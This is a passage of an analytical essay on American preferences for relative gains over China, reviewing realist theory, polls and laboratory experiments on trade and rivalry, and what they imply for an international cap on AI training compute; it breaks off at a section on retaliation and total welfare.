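# American preferences for relative gains against China: the survey and laboratory evidence, and what it implies for AI compute caps

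## Relative gains, absolute gains and compute caps

A country's absolute gain from an international agreement is how much it benefits, regardless of what other countries receive. Its relative gain is how much more or less it benefits than another country. If a trade agreement adds $2 billion to the American economy and $5 billion to the Chinese one, the United States has an absolute gain of $2 billion and a relative loss of $3 billion. Someone who cares only about absolute gains would accept the agreement, but someone who also cares about relative gains might reject it, even though both countries would be poorer without it.

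Some Americans reject agreements that would benefit both countries when the partner is China, and some accept losses for their own country if China loses more. Researchers have measured these preferences with surveys and laboratory experiments, mostly about trade and security. The results are relevant to a newer idea, an international agreement to limit the computing power used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States leads in AI, so it has the most to give up under a limit, and many versions of one would improve China's relative position. The trade surveys were not designed to test whether Americans would accept that, so applying their results to compute limits requires some argument.

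### Why a government might care who gains more

The worry about relative gains belongs to realism, a school of international relations that starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect them. In a 1979 passage quoted in Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Kenneth Waltz, a central realist theorist, argued that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" and not only whether both sides will gain. If the gain splits two to one, the state with the larger share may use the surplus to damage or destroy the other. Waltz's argument holds even if neither state is malicious, because each is uncertain what the other might intend later.

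Grieco used this point to predict, in a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), that a state will stay out of a cooperative arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining relatively more, even when its own absolute gains are large. He called states "defensive positionalists" to distinguish the fear that others will rise in rank from the desire for the highest rank. He allowed that some states may want rank for its own sake, but thought that all of them have the fear.

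His examples come from friendly countries, where one would expect the worry to be weakest. By the accounts Grieco cites, Europe's attempt at an Economic and Monetary Union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the gain. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, and dropped its opposition once it worried less about its share of the gains compared with Sweden's. A Swedish offer to put up most of the money for a Nordic development bank helped. These cases show that governments cared how the gains were divided, but they are weaker evidence that security was the reason. The Norwegians may simply have wanted a fair deal, since Grieco's own notes give Norway and Sweden as a pair of countries with a real assurance that they will not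 fight each other.

Grieco's opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, hold that governments mostly pursue absolute gains and that international institutions can help them do it. They accept that relative gains sometimes matter. Robert Keohane limited this to contests over goods such as status, which one side can gain only at the other's expense, and Charles Lipson expected it only in security relationships.

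Two 1991 papers shifted the debate from whether states care about relative gains to when they do. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) observed that most writers attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. His model instead attributes concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. On this view, a government that wants only its own people's welfare will still worry about its partner's gains if the partner could later use them against it, and can stop worrying if that becomes impossible.

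Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors. He argued that the effect shrinks with more than two competitors, because a state that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind the others. It also shrinks when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each side does best by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Snidal concluded that relative gains could not support the realist case in general, but that they may matter when a small number of states are most central. To the extent that the AI race is between two countries, the United States and China, it is the kind of case in which he thought relative gains could matter.

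Grieco did not accept either model. In the 1993 exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

Steven Miller goes further in a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). He argues that anything important enough to have military uses can be divided, and that when two states divide a dollar, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other, so all gains are relative. This fits limits on each side's computing power rather well, because the two sides would be dividing computing power much as they would the dollar. It fits the rest of an AI agreement badly, because an agreement that makes a disaster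 less likely can make both Americans and Chinese safer.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco also wrote the idea as an equation for a state's utility, meaning how good an outcome is from that state's point of view:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's. The term in brackets is the gap between them, and k is the state's sensitivity to that gap. Grieco took k to be greater than zero even between allies. If k were zero, only the absolute gain would count.

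If a deal brings the state 2 and its partner 5, in any unit, the gap is 3 and U = 2 − 3k. A state with k = 0.5 gets U = 0.5, and a state with k = 1 gets U = −1. Grieco does not say how U translates into a decision. Lieshout's natural reading is that the state accepts the deal when U is above zero and refuses it when U is below zero. On this reading, the deal fails once k exceeds 2/3. For any deal in which both sides gain and the partner gains more, the threshold is the state's own gain divided by the gap, V/(W − V). For a given gain, a wider gap therefore lowers the sensitivity at which the state refuses.

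Lieshout found that Grieco's formula is weaker than the claim it is meant to express. In his example, a state expects to gain 25, its partner expects to gain 60, and k, the weight the state puts on the gap, is 0.7. Grieco's claim implies that the state refuses because its partner gains more, but the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout considers this a defect. For studying public opinion it is closer to an advantage, because the formula allows for people who dislike an unequal deal but still accept it.

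He also objects that the formula leaves out what happens if there is no deal, and this objection matters more for agreements about danger. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will form an alliance even if its ally gains far more. The state with k = 1 scored the deal of 2 and 5 at −1 and refused it, which makes sense if refusing changes nothing. But if refusing leaves both sides 3 worse off, V and W are both −3, the gap is zero and U is −3. That is worse than −1, so the state should now sign, though it dislikes falling behind as much as before.

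The equation also applies to losses. Suppose a tariff costs the United States 1 and China 4. Then U = −1 + 3k, which is above zero once k exceeds 1/3, so anyone sensitive enough to the gap to refuse the deal of 2 and 5 should also support the tariff. This doesn't fit well with the "defensive" in Grieco's label. A state that only fears falling behind has no obvious reason to accept a loss for a bigger lead, but the equation uses the same k whether the gap favours the state or its partner. An experiment can test whether people weigh the two kinds of gap equally.

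Powell doubted that the equation describes what states want. In *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), he allows that it may serve as a reduced form, a shorthand for the result of a longer calculation about future dangers. A state may behave as if it disliked the gap when it actually dislikes the risk the gap creates. He writes that a utility function with those two terms may be right for one model but not for all of them. The same doubt applies to individuals, since a person who rejects a deal because China gains more may dislike the gap itself or may be thinking about the risk of war.

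### The larger gain and the broken promise

People also reject agreements with rivals because they expect the rival to cheat, which is a separate worry from relative gains. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) starts from this worry, since states answer to no higher authority and so cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. The Italian article *L'orizzonte della cooperazione* sets out the realist reply that a cheated state loses the benefits it expected from one project, while a state whose resources shrink every year relative to its neighbour's may eventually lose its independence.

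If inspectors could count every AI chip in both countries and neither government could hide one, there would be no reason to fear cheating. The worry about relative gains would be just as strong, because it concerns what happens when China fully complies with the agreement. Inspection and penalties deal with cheating, while an unequal split calls for better terms or a side payment like the one Sweden offered Norway.

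In an opinion poll, fear of cheating is easy to confuse with worry about relative gains. A respondent who opposes an AI treaty with China may be worried about secret data centres, losing the lead, or both, and would answer "oppose" in each case. To measure only the worry about relative gains, a survey has to vary who gains more and hold everything else constant, including how far respondents can trust the other side.

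### What a compute cap fixes

Developers train AI models by running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips, and this computing power is called "compute". A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much compute states or firms may use to train AI systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a simple cap on the compute used to train an AI, which the signatories raise in steps as certain conditions are met. Raising it far enough would amount to ending the agreement. Finke expects AI development to continue under the cap, because better training data and algorithms would still improve the models.

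A cap on two countries has to fix a ratio between them, even if the negotiators never discuss it. The compute ratio is the computing power that the cap allows the United States, divided by the power that it allows China. A trade agreement leaves the shares to the market, and economists can argue for years about who did better. A cap states both allowances in its text, so anyone can calculate the ratio. A single limit for all countries sets the ratio at 1, and the leader gives up more because it has to come down to the limit while a country behind may rise to it. Finke describes how a country that was well behind and stayed outside the agreement stands on "roughly equal footing" with the leading signatories once it has enough chips for a training run at the limit.

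A cap can improve China's relative position in three different senses. The figures in the table are invented and assume that, without a cap, the United States would have 100 units of compute for training AI and China would have 20.

| | United States | China | Compute ratio | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| The gap narrows | 40 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Parity | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
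| China leads | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | −10 |

A cap of 40 units for the United States and 20 for China takes 60 units from the United States and none from China, but still leaves the United States with twice as much compute. A 20-to-20 cap removes that lead. A 30-to-40 cap lets China double its compute and overtake the United States. The United States has the least compute under parity, 20 units against 30 when China leads. A voter who cared only about the amount of American compute would therefore rank the 30-to-40 cap above parity, while a voter who cared about staying level with China would rank it last.

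V and W in Grieco's formula stand for everything each country gets from a policy, not just compute. A cap takes compute away and, if it works, makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it makes both countries equally safer but takes more compute from the United States. China then gains more, but the United States may still be better off than without the cap. If so, the cap is a win-win policy, meaning that both countries benefit, equally or not. Someone who does not believe that AI is dangerous will see only lost compute for the United States. Two people can therefore give opposite answers about the same cap even if they have the same views about China.

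The starting point of 100 to 20 matters as much as the caps do. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but a lead in time does not convert into a ratio of compute. If China would catch up without any agreement, even a parity cap takes less away from the United States than the table suggests. This is a version of Lieshout's point about the missing alternative.

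### How survey experiments work

Waltz and Grieco wrote about states, so we can't infer from their argument whether American voters care which country gains more. Researchers usually test this with a survey experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a text.

A survey experiment can test whether Americans mind China gaining more from a trade agreement. Everyone reads a short description of the agreement, which says that it will benefit both countries. A computer randomly assigns about half of them to a treatment group, which reads one more sentence saying that China will benefit more than the United States. The rest, the control group, read nothing more. Everyone then rates the agreement, for example from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 6 ("strongly favor"). The researchers subtract the control group's mean rating from the treatment group's to estimate the effect of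 the extra sentence.

The coin toss justifies that conclusion. An ordinary poll might find that people who believe China gains more from trade also dislike trade, but those people may differ from others in age, party or job, and any of these could be the reason. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly over the two groups, apart from chance. Chance can still produce a gap, especially in small samples, so researchers report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the sentence had no effect. A small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the effect may still be small.

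Mean support can also fall without a majority becoming opposed. Suppose that in a control group of 100 people, 60 answer 5 and 40 answer 2, for a mean of 3.8 and a clear majority in favour. If the treatment moves all 60 supporters from 5 to 4, the mean falls to 3.2, but 60 per cent are still in favour. If it instead moves 20 supporters from 5 to 2, the mean also falls to 3.2, but 60 per cent are now against. The measured effect is a drop of 0.6 in both cases, so a politician who wants to know which one occurred needs the distribution of answers as well as the mean.

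Random assignment can show that the extra sentence changed people's answers, but not why. Reading that China will gain more might make one respondent think of the Chinese navy, another of a lopsided deal, and a third of the United States being second. Researchers try to separate these reasons by changing another detail, such as naming China for half of the respondents and leaving the country unnamed for the rest, or by asking people to explain their answers in their own words.

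## Giving up gains to stay ahead of a rival

In its strictest form, a preference for relative gains means knowingly accepting less for one's own country so that a rival does not get ahead. An American who opposes a trade deal because China would gain more may not think she is giving anything up, if she expects a better deal next year or doubts that the promised American gains will arrive. Respondents in the survey experiment that Yeung and Quek describe in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* wanted the larger share of a joint gain, which does not require a sacrifice either.

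To show this preference, a question has to state how much the respondent's own side gives up and how the choice changes the gap between the two sides. Suppose an open trade policy brings the United States 6 and its rival 10, in any unit, while a restrictive policy brings the United States 4 and its rival 3. Under the restrictive policy, the United States gives up 2 and turns a deficit of 4 into a lead of 1. Someone who cares only about absolute gains picks the open policy. In Grieco's formula the open policy scores 6 − 4k and the restrictive one 4 + k, so a respondent prefers the restrictive policy once k, her sensitivity to the gap, exceeds 0.4. By increasing the loss for some respondents, a researcher could find how large it must be before most people give up the lead.

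Many poll questions on trade with a rival give either the cost of restricting trade or the gap between the two countries, and leave respondents to guess the other. If a question omits the cost, respondents can choose the restrictive policy because they think it is also better for the United States. If it omits the gap, they may accept higher prices to protect factory jobs or to punish the Chinese government for its human rights record.

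### Japan in 1990

A 1990 NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll came close to this design, with Japan as the rival. It asked Americans which of two situations they would prefer. In Situation A the American economy "grows at a high rate", but the Japanese economy grows even faster, and over several years Japan becomes the world's leading economic power. In Situation B the American economy grows more slowly than in A but faster than Japan's, and the United States remains the leading economic power. *The Moral Economy of the American Crowd* (2018), on the blog Just the Social Facts, reports that 86 per cent preferred B, 9 per cent preferred A and 5 per cent were unsure.

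The preference for B hardly varied between groups. It was chosen by 84 per cent of non-white respondents, 82 per cent of people with graduate degrees and 82 per cent of those who had voted for Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate, in 1988. The blog's author cites these figures against the political scientist Diana Mutz, who has attributed opposition to free trade to feelings of cultural superiority and, more recently, to white men's fear of losing their dominance. The author suggests instead that people see trade as a competition in which first place matters. The subgroup figures support that reading of this question, but a view so widely shared in 1990 can't explain why Americans disagree about trade.

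The blog also concludes that 86 per cent favoured a lower standard of living for themselves just to keep the United States ahead. That conclusion is too strong, because the question did not specify how much slower American growth would be. If growth fell from 4 per cent a year to 3, the economy would be about 9 per cent smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been, but if growth fell only to 3.9, it would be about 1 per cent smaller. Respondents who imagined the second case were giving up very little, and the poll does not show which case they imagined.

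Respondents may also have chosen B because they expected it to make Americans richer in the long run, since the leading economy has more say over trade rules and finance. Powell's point about the reduced form applies here, because someone who reasons this way gives the same answer as someone who simply wants to be first. Fear of attack is a less likely reason than it would be with China, because Japan was an American ally.

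The survey asked everyone the same question, so it had no control group. Asking half of the sample about Canada overtaking the United States would have shown how much of the answer was about Japan. Giving half the same growth rates without mentioning the leading power would have shown how much that status mattered. The margin of 86 to 9 is far too wide to be chance, so most Americans clearly cared about more than their own growth. But the question described the lost growth vaguely and the loss of first place concretely, and respondents did not have to give up anything themselves.

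The following year, the Detroit Free Press and Chunichi Newspapers surveyed 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Japan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Favor Curbs on Japanese Imports, Poll Finds* (1991), a majority of the Americans wanted restrictions on Japanese imports even if that meant higher prices, and nearly 80 per cent called Japanese investments a serious threat to the American economy. The import question mentioned higher prices but not the relative size of the two economies, so respondents could have favored restrictions to save jobs in Detroit without caring which economy was larger.

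### A trade war that hurts China more

An experiment from the first trade war with China put numbers on both sides' losses. Gadarian and McDowell (2019), political scientists at Syracuse University, ran it in autumn 2018 as part of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an academic survey weighted to represent American adults. They reported it in a guest post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Their 576 respondents read that a bipartisan group in Congress was considering trade sanctions against a country for unfair trade practices, that the country would retaliate, and that a trade war would follow. The country was China, Canada or Mexico, chosen at random. The size of the losses also varied at random:

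| Fall in US exports to the partner | Fall in the partner's exports to the US | Who loses more |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $5 billion | United States, by $20 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | neither |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | partner, by $400 billion |

Respondents then rated the sanctions from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 5 ("strongly support"). Across all three countries, Republicans averaged 3.8 and Democrats 1.8. The losses had no statistically detectable effect on Democrats' support. Among Republicans who read about China, support was 0.72 points higher when American exporters lost $100 billion and China lost $500 billion than when American exporters lost $25 billion and China $5 billion (p < 0.05).

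The experiment varies the size of the losses and their distribution together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But a larger American loss should reduce support, so if Republicans were still more supportive, the larger Chinese loss must have more than offset that effect.

That argument only works if respondents saw both numbers as losses, which is doubtful. A fall of $500 billion in Chinese exports to the United States means Americans buy $500 billion less from China, and people who think imports destroy American jobs will count that as a benefit. The most popular scenario improves the American trade balance by $400 billion, and the least popular one worsens it by $20 billion. A Republican with k = 0, who cared only about American jobs and judged trade by its balance, would have given the same answers.

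The sanctions were also a response to unfair practices. A respondent may have accepted the American loss to get a better deal later, reasoning that China would give in quickly if it lost $500 billion but could ignore the sanctions if it lost $5 billion. A cleaner version of the experiment would fix the American loss at $50 billion, vary only the Chinese loss, and describe both as lost national income instead of lost exports.

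The sample is also small. Each of the nine combinations of three countries and three sets of losses had about 64 respondents. If three in eight were Republicans, that leaves 24 per combination, so the difference of 0.72 rests on about 48 people. If their ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.1 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 0.1 to 1.4. Only a difference above 0.6 would then be statistically significant, so the published figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

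The significant result is also only one of 18 comparisons, from two parties, three countries and three pairs of loss scenarios. At the 5 per cent level, about one of the 18 would be significant by chance even if the losses had no effect on anyone. The significant comparison is the one that a theory of relative gains would predict, which counts in its favour. Still, the result is only suggestive and needs a larger replication, and I would put more weight on its direction than on the 0.72.

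We can learn little from the lack of change in Democrats' support. Gadarian and McDowell attributed the sanctions to a bipartisan group to avoid triggering party loyalty, but a trade war with China was President Trump's policy in 2018. Democrats, whose support averaged 1.8 out of 5, may have rejected the sanctions whatever numbers they were shown.

### Paying higher prices for less trade with China

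By 2026 Americans had more experience of the costs of a trade war, including tariffs on Chinese goods that peaked at 145 per cent in 2025. In March 2026 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, worked with NPR and Ipsos to ask 1,025 adults whether they favoured significantly reducing trade with China, even if it led to greater costs for American consumers. Support was 34 per cent, down from 57 per cent in 2021 (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 2026), and 62 per cent were opposed (Montanaro, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*, NPR, 2026).

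Republicans were the exception, with 59 per cent in favour, compared with 28 per cent of Independents and 21 per cent of Democrats. Support was 66 per cent among Republicans who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement and 47 per cent among other Republicans.

Montanaro attributes the fall since 2021 to rising prices, and the fall is what one would expect if people promise to pay more in polls than they want to pay in shops. But views of China also changed. The share of Americans who call it an adversary fell from 29 to 21 per cent, while the share who call it a rival rose from 31 to 37 per cent. Many Democrats and Independents may also have turned against cutting trade because Trump was doing it. Like the 1991 poll on Japan, the question mentions what Americans would give up but not how their economy would compare with the rival's. If respondents had read that less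 trade would keep the American economy ahead of China's, more of them might have accepted the loss.

The same poll suggests that many tariff supporters did not think they were making a sacrifice. Among Republicans, 64 per cent said the tariffs had been good for the American economy, 66 per cent said they had been good for creating jobs, and eight in ten said they had been bad for the Chinese economy. Someone who believed that the tariffs helped the United States and hurt China could support them while caring only about absolute gains.

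Among Republicans, 54 per cent said the tariffs had been bad for the American cost of living, and 74 per cent wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods. These add up to 128 per cent, so at least 28 per cent of Republicans gave both answers. In the whole sample, 76 per cent saw harm to the cost of living and 38 per cent wanted higher tariffs, so at least 14 per cent gave both answers. These people accept higher prices in return for something else, but for many of them it may be jobs rather than the lead over China.

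Support for restricting technology is much higher, with 69 per cent of respondents and 61 per cent of Democrats backing a ban on selling sensitive high-tech products to China. Respondents did not have to weigh the ban against lost sales or higher prices, so the figure can't be compared with the 34 per cent who would reduce trade even at a cost. Polls that make people choose between AI safety and a lead over China at least include a trade-off.

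### Burning other people's money

Laboratory experiments, unlike polls, can make people pay for their choices. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested whether people would spend their own money to destroy somebody else's. Their 116 participants, mostly students, played at the University of Warwick in anonymous groups of four. Each player received an experimental currency and could bet it over ten rounds. Two players in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received more to bet with and an extra gift. After the betting, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

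The players could then destroy one another's money by giving up 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 units of their own for each unit destroyed, depending on the session. Nobody could gain money this way, and everyone made the decision only once, so nobody could build a reputation. The instructions used the word "eliminate" rather than "burn", which is Zizzo and Oswald's term. Of the players, 62.5 per cent burned some of the others' money, and the average player had almost half of his or her earnings burned.

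At a price of 0.25, a player gives up 1 to take 4 from another, as with the tariff in the previous section. In a two-person version, a player following Grieco's formula would again do this only if k were above 1/3. At a price of 0.02, k would only have to be above about 0.02. The share of players who burned didn't change with the price, though under the formula it should have fallen as the price rose. The average amount burned did fall, from about 940 units to about 525 when the price reached 0.25. So the players weren't simply buying a better relative position, and their behaviour gives no good estimate of k.

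The stakes were low. At the highest price, burning the average amount, 525 units, cost the burner roughly 80 pence. Burning may have been free for some, since players whose balance fell below zero still went home with their £3 participation fee, and about 30 per cent of burners ended up in that position. Zizzo and Oswald checked for this and found that bankrupt burners had not burned significantly more than the others. They also thought misunderstanding could explain only a little of the burning, because 58 per cent still burned in the sessions with extra verbal instructions, even after they excluded participants who seemed confused. But players could only destroy money, not give it away, so after 45 minutes in the laboratory some may have burned because it was the one option they had.

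Players burned others' money for different reasons depending on their own position. Those without the gift destroyed much more of others' gift money than of their betting winnings. Concern for relative position alone can't explain this, because a pound widens the gap equally wherever it comes from. Zizzo and Oswald conclude that these players cared about whether the others deserved their money.

The United States is in the position of the favoured players, who had a lead to protect. The amount a player burned had no clear relation to how much money he or she held, but the favoured players chose different targets from the disadvantaged ones, going after betting winnings more than gifts. About 15 per cent of the favoured burners in the 1998 sessions destroyed at least as much of the disadvantaged players' money as of the other favoured player's, which no disadvantaged burner did. Zizzo and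 Oswald think that the favoured players burned others' money partly because they expected the others to burn theirs. One wrote in the questionnaire that he had known what was coming, "So I fried them first".

### Helping one's own group or harming the other

Zizzo and Oswald's players acted for themselves, but a voter chooses a policy for a whole country. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv developed a game in 2008 that separates the wish to help one's own group from the wish to harm another group. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) describes the choices in this game. Each player can keep a sum of money, pay it into a pool that benefits only the player's own group, or pay it into a pool that gives the group the same benefit and also takes money from a rival group.

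The harmful pool gives a player's group no more than the harmless one, so players who choose it want to hurt the other side or widen the gap. In an older game without the harmless pool, about 30 per cent of players paid into the harmful one. When Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv offered both, about 6 per cent did. This is a weaker test than money burning because harming the rivals costs the player's group nothing extra, yet few players did it.

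The groups in that experiment were artificial, so their members had no reason to dislike the other group. Weisel and Böhm repeated it with 395 fans of four German football clubs. Each fan decided what to do with €40, though only six, drawn at random, were paid. Twenty-three per cent chose to harm the other group. The share was no higher among fans facing a bitter rival, such as Dortmund fans facing Schalke fans, than among fans facing supporters of their own club.

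Weisel and Böhm then changed the game so that one pool helped both groups and the other helped only the player's own. Either pool gave the player's group the same amount, so helping the other side cost nothing. This time rivalry mattered a great deal, and 60 per cent of fans facing a bitter rival chose the pool that helped only their own group. The same pattern appeared among 1,550 German students who supported political parties. Against supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party, 85 per cent of those who contributed chose not to help the other side, even though helping was free. Only about half chose to harm the other side when that was the alternative.

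People seem to find it easier to deny a rival a benefit than to inflict a loss. If this holds between countries, Americans should be more willing to turn down a deal that helps China than to start a trade war that damages it. The Republicans in Gadarian and McDowell's experiment don't fit this pattern well, but they were judging a punishment for unfair trade, and no Chinese exporter lost money because of their answers. German football fans are also very different from American voters, and the experiments with them don't show that people would give up any of their own group's money to keep a rival from gaining, since denying help was free.

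People sometimes compete harder with compatriots than with foreigners. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, gave people in 51 countries ten units of money, each worth a minute of the average local wage, to spend on attacking another player's money or defending their own. They lost whatever they spent. In all 51 countries, people on average spent more against a compatriot than against a foreigner. In a further study of 400 people in Britain, participants trusted compatriots with more money and also attacked them harder.

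Romano and colleagues drew each participant's foreign opponents from 25 countries so that stereotypes about particular nations would average out. Their study is therefore a good test of how people treat foreigners in general, but a poor test of rivalry with China. The result does count against the idea that an American will give up gains to beat a Chinese opponent simply because the opponent is foreign.

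### American and Chinese players

In *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation*, Kuroda, Li and colleagues had American and Chinese university students play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with someone from their own country or the other, and asked them what they expected the other player to do. The Chinese students cooperated less than the American students overall, and women cooperated more than men.

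This game can't show whether anyone gives up gains to stay ahead, because refusing to cooperate pays best and never leaves a player with less than the other. A student will refuse whether they want money, fear being cheated or want to beat the other country. To distinguish these motives, a game would have to pay each player more for cooperating than for refusing, while paying their partner even more, so that only someone who minded the gap would refuse.

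The answers may also depend on when people play the game. The researchers ran it in December 2020 and again in March 2022. Durham University (2022) reports that the Chinese participants viewed the Americans more negatively the second time, and links the change to geopolitical events in between.

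## Opposing trade deals from which China gains more

The football fans in Weisel and Böhm's games were more willing to deny a rival a benefit than to inflict a loss. A government can likewise refuse a trade deal that would help another country or adopt a restriction that hurts it. Yeung and Quek asked Americans about both in August 2018, in the early months of the first trade war with China. Their survey experiment is the most direct test of whether Americans mind China gaining more from a deal that also benefits the United States.

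### Eight versions of a trade proposal

Yeung and Quek recruited 1,733 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Each respondent read one of eight randomly assigned versions of a proposal to change American limits on imports from another country. The country was either China or an unnamed "Country X", the proposal was either to remove import limits or to impose them, and the text either ended after describing the effects or added one more sentence.

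Respondents who read about removing limits were told that this would raise the welfare of both American citizens and the other country's citizens (a win-win policy). Half of them also read the extra sentence, which was that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. Respondents who read about imposing limits were told that Americans would gain and the other country's citizens would lose (a win-lose policy). Here the extra sentence was that the foreign losses would be significantly greater than the American gains. Everyone then rated the proposal from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 6 ("strongly favor") and explained the rating in their own words.

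Each comparison is between two groups of roughly 217 people, who read texts that differ by a single sentence. Earlier experiments were less suited to this purpose. Rousseau changed only the name of the trade partner, while Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro changed both the partner and the division of the gains. Mutz and Kim compared a partner that gained jobs with one that lost them, so a larger American lead always came with harm to foreigners.

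The table gives the average ratings that Yeung and Quek report. The midpoint of the scale is 3.

| Policy | Partner | Without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (both gain) | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 | 0.0004 |
| Remove limits (both gain) | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 | 0.083 |
| Impose limits (partner loses) | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 | 0.006 |
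| Impose limits (partner loses) | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 | 0.0001 |

### When both countries gain

Support for opening trade with China fell by 0.71 points when respondents read that Chinese citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.3 to 1.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall was 0.29 points for Country X, with an interval from 0.6 points to no change.

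Average support stayed above the midpoint in all four groups. Reading that China would gain significantly more lowered support for the deal, but people in that group still rated it 3.69 on average, which is mild approval.

Yeung and Quek counted everyone who answered 4, 5 or 6 as a supporter of the deal. When respondents learned that the partner would gain more, the share of supporters fell by 10.7 percentage points if the partner was China (p = 0.017) and by 5.9 points if it was Country X (p = 0.15). The lost supporters can't account for the whole drop in the average rating of the China deal, because even if each of them had gone from 6 to 0, the average would have fallen by only 0.64. Other respondents must have lowered their ratings without changing sides.

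The article gives only the change in the share of supporters, but the averages and standard deviations limit the possible shares. Given its average and standard deviation, the first China group must have contained at least about 55 per cent supporters. The share was 10.7 points lower among those who read that China would gain more, so at least 44 per cent of them still supported the deal, and the true figure may well be a majority. The same arithmetic gives at least 61 per cent for Country X.

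Among respondents who read nothing about unequal gains, support was 0.49 points lower for a deal with China than for one with Country X (p is about 0.006, calculated from the published averages and spreads). Reading about unequal gains reduced support by 0.42 points more when the partner was China, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Yeung and Quek conclude that Americans' concern about unequal gains is especially strong towards China. This is most likely right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the concern exists.

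### When the partner loses

Grieco's formula predicts that anyone whose sensitivity to the gap, k, is above zero will like the win-lose policy better when the partner loses more, and that anyone with a k of zero will not care. Suppose that under import limits the United States gains 2 and the partner loses 1, in any unit. Then U = 2 + 3k. If the partner loses 5 instead, U = 2 + 7k.

When respondents read that Chinese losses would be greater than American gains, their average support for import limits fell from 3.39 to 2.82, from just above the midpoint to just below it. For Country X it fell from 3.38 to 2.58. The share of supporters fell by 8.2 percentage points for China (p = 0.084) and by 14.7 for Country X (p = 0.0016). Average support fell by 0.23 points less for China than for Country X, as one would expect if some people enjoyed seeing a rival lose, but that difference could easily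 be due to chance.

Yeung and Quek explain this with other-regarding preferences, meaning that people care how others fare and are unwilling to harm them. On their account, a respondent who reads about import limits wants her country to do better than its partner, but not at someone else's direct expense. When the harm is large enough, her reluctance to cause it outweighs her wish for her country to do better. They expected this reluctance to matter only for the win-lose policy, because refusing a win-win deal leaves foreigners where they were, while imposing limits makes them worse off. They draw on psychological research which holds that people need to think well of themselves and that hurting others makes this harder.

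By using the word "offset" for this, they assume that people wished to gain more but that other motives outweighed the wish. The ratings alone cannot establish that, because they record only the net result. The same ratings would appear if people disliked falling behind China and disliked doing harm, but had no wish to pull further ahead. This would fit Grieco's own description of states as "defensive positionalists" better than his formula does.

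The written answers give some support to the idea that people are unwilling to harm the other country. Yeung and Quek took the 883 answers from people who had read about the win-lose policy, set aside 115 they could not interpret, and sorted the rest by the reason given. The categories were concern about others (such as "I oppose because it will strongly hurt the other country"), self-serving reasons (such as wanting what is better for one's own country), fear of retaliation, and everything else.

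When China was the partner, the share of answers that expressed concern for others was 16 percentage points higher among people who had read the extra sentence (p = 0.001), and the share of self-serving answers was 16 points lower. When the partner was Country X, concern for others rose by 13 points and self-serving answers fell by 16. Most respondents who expressed concern for others wrote that they did not want to harm foreigners or make them suffer. Some wrote about equality or fairness, and a small minority described themselves as citizens of the world. Yeung and Quek also counted words using a published dictionary of moral vocabulary and their own list, to check that the result did not depend on who sorted the answers, and both counts supported the result.

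These answers are useful, but they may not give the real reasons for people's ratings. People who have just read that Chinese citizens will lose a great deal have more reason to mention them, whatever decided their rating. Some may also have preferred to give a kind reason for an opinion they held on other grounds, such as a belief in free trade. Yeung and Quek sorted only the answers about the win-lose policy, so their results cannot explain why people disliked a win-win deal from which China gained more.

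### Retaliation, future favours and total welfare

Americans might oppose hurting China for reasons that have nothing to do with kindness. Yeung and Quek examined three such reasons.

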